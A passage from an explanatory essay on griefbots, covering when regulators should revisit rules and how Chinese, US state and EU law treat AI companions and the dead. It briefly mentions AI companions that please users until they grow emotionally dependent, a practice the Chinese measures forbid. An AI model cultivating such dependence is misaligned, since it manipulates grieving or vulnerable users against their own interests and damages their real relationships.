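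Waiting also does less harm for some decisions than for others. The daughter can keep her father's e-mails and build a griefbot in 2030 if she still wants one, but a dying man who wants to record his stories can't wait. Recording him now doesn't commit his family to a simulation, so an unsure family should record first and decide about the griefbot later. A regulator can easily loosen strict rules later, but tightening loose ones may take bots away from people who have become attached to them.

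A regulator should say in advance what will make it look at its rules again. For griefbots, sensible triggers would be:

- A company replaces the underlying model, or adds lasting memory, a cloned voice or video.
- A griefbot gains the power to send messages, spend money or sign documents.
- AI matches ordinary adults on new personal problems at the first attempt, across several fresh sets of problems.
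- A study that follows mourners for a year finds clear benefit or harm.
- Two years pass without any of these.

Companies can use the same list. For a simpler test, families can agree on a date a few months ahead, and on that date ask the person who uses the griefbot, and someone who knows her well, whether it is helping her.

### What the law requires

China has the most detailed rules. Its measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026 and apply to programs that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Companies must assess a service's safety before launch, again if new technology changes it significantly, and when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

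The measures also cover most of the decisions that don't depend on the date. Companies must tell users that they are talking to AI, let them leave easily, and give notice before closing a service. They may not offer virtual relatives or partners to anyone under 18, so Sam's bot would be illegal. They also may not please users to the point of making them emotionally dependent and damaging their real relationships. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's translation (2026), companies must remind all users about time after every two hours of continuous use, including users who show no signs of dependence.

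None of the measures' 32 articles mentions the dead. A griefbot that offers companionship seems to fit the definition, but the measures don't specify who can consent on a dead person's behalf. Fines are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a service has endangered someone's life or health, although officials can also order a company to stop the service. Latham & Watkins thinks the measures probably don't cover companies based abroad.

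A second set of Chinese rules, published as a draft in April 2026, would forbid digital humans with a specific person's identifiable features unless that person consents, as Science and Technology Daily's *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* (2026) reports. The draft would also require companies to delete personal information when someone withdraws consent, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures*. A dead person can't give or withdraw consent, so the final rules will need to specify whether relatives can do so instead.

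American states have done less. Xin Yanyan (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares China's approach with laws in New York and California, which she argues treat AI as a neutral tool, leave users to decide what kind of relationship they want with it, and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm. She is broadly right, but the laws go slightly further. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires companion bots to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a person. California's, in force since January 2026, requires similar reminders for users the company knows are minors, and lets people who have been harmed sue. Neither law, as passed, forbids a bot that plays a child's dead mother. A writer at Just Security argues that the United States should regulate such risks at the federal level, more proactively and comprehensively.

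Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The requirement would give some protection to someone in the position of the woman on the video call, but it does not address advertising in a dead person's voice or twenty-year contracts.

European data protection law doesn't cover the dead either, as Spitale and Germani point out, although member states can pass their own rules. It does protect the living people who appear in a dead person's messages. If the daughter lives in the EU and gives her father's e-mails to a griefbot company, her brother has rights over any details they contain about his divorce.
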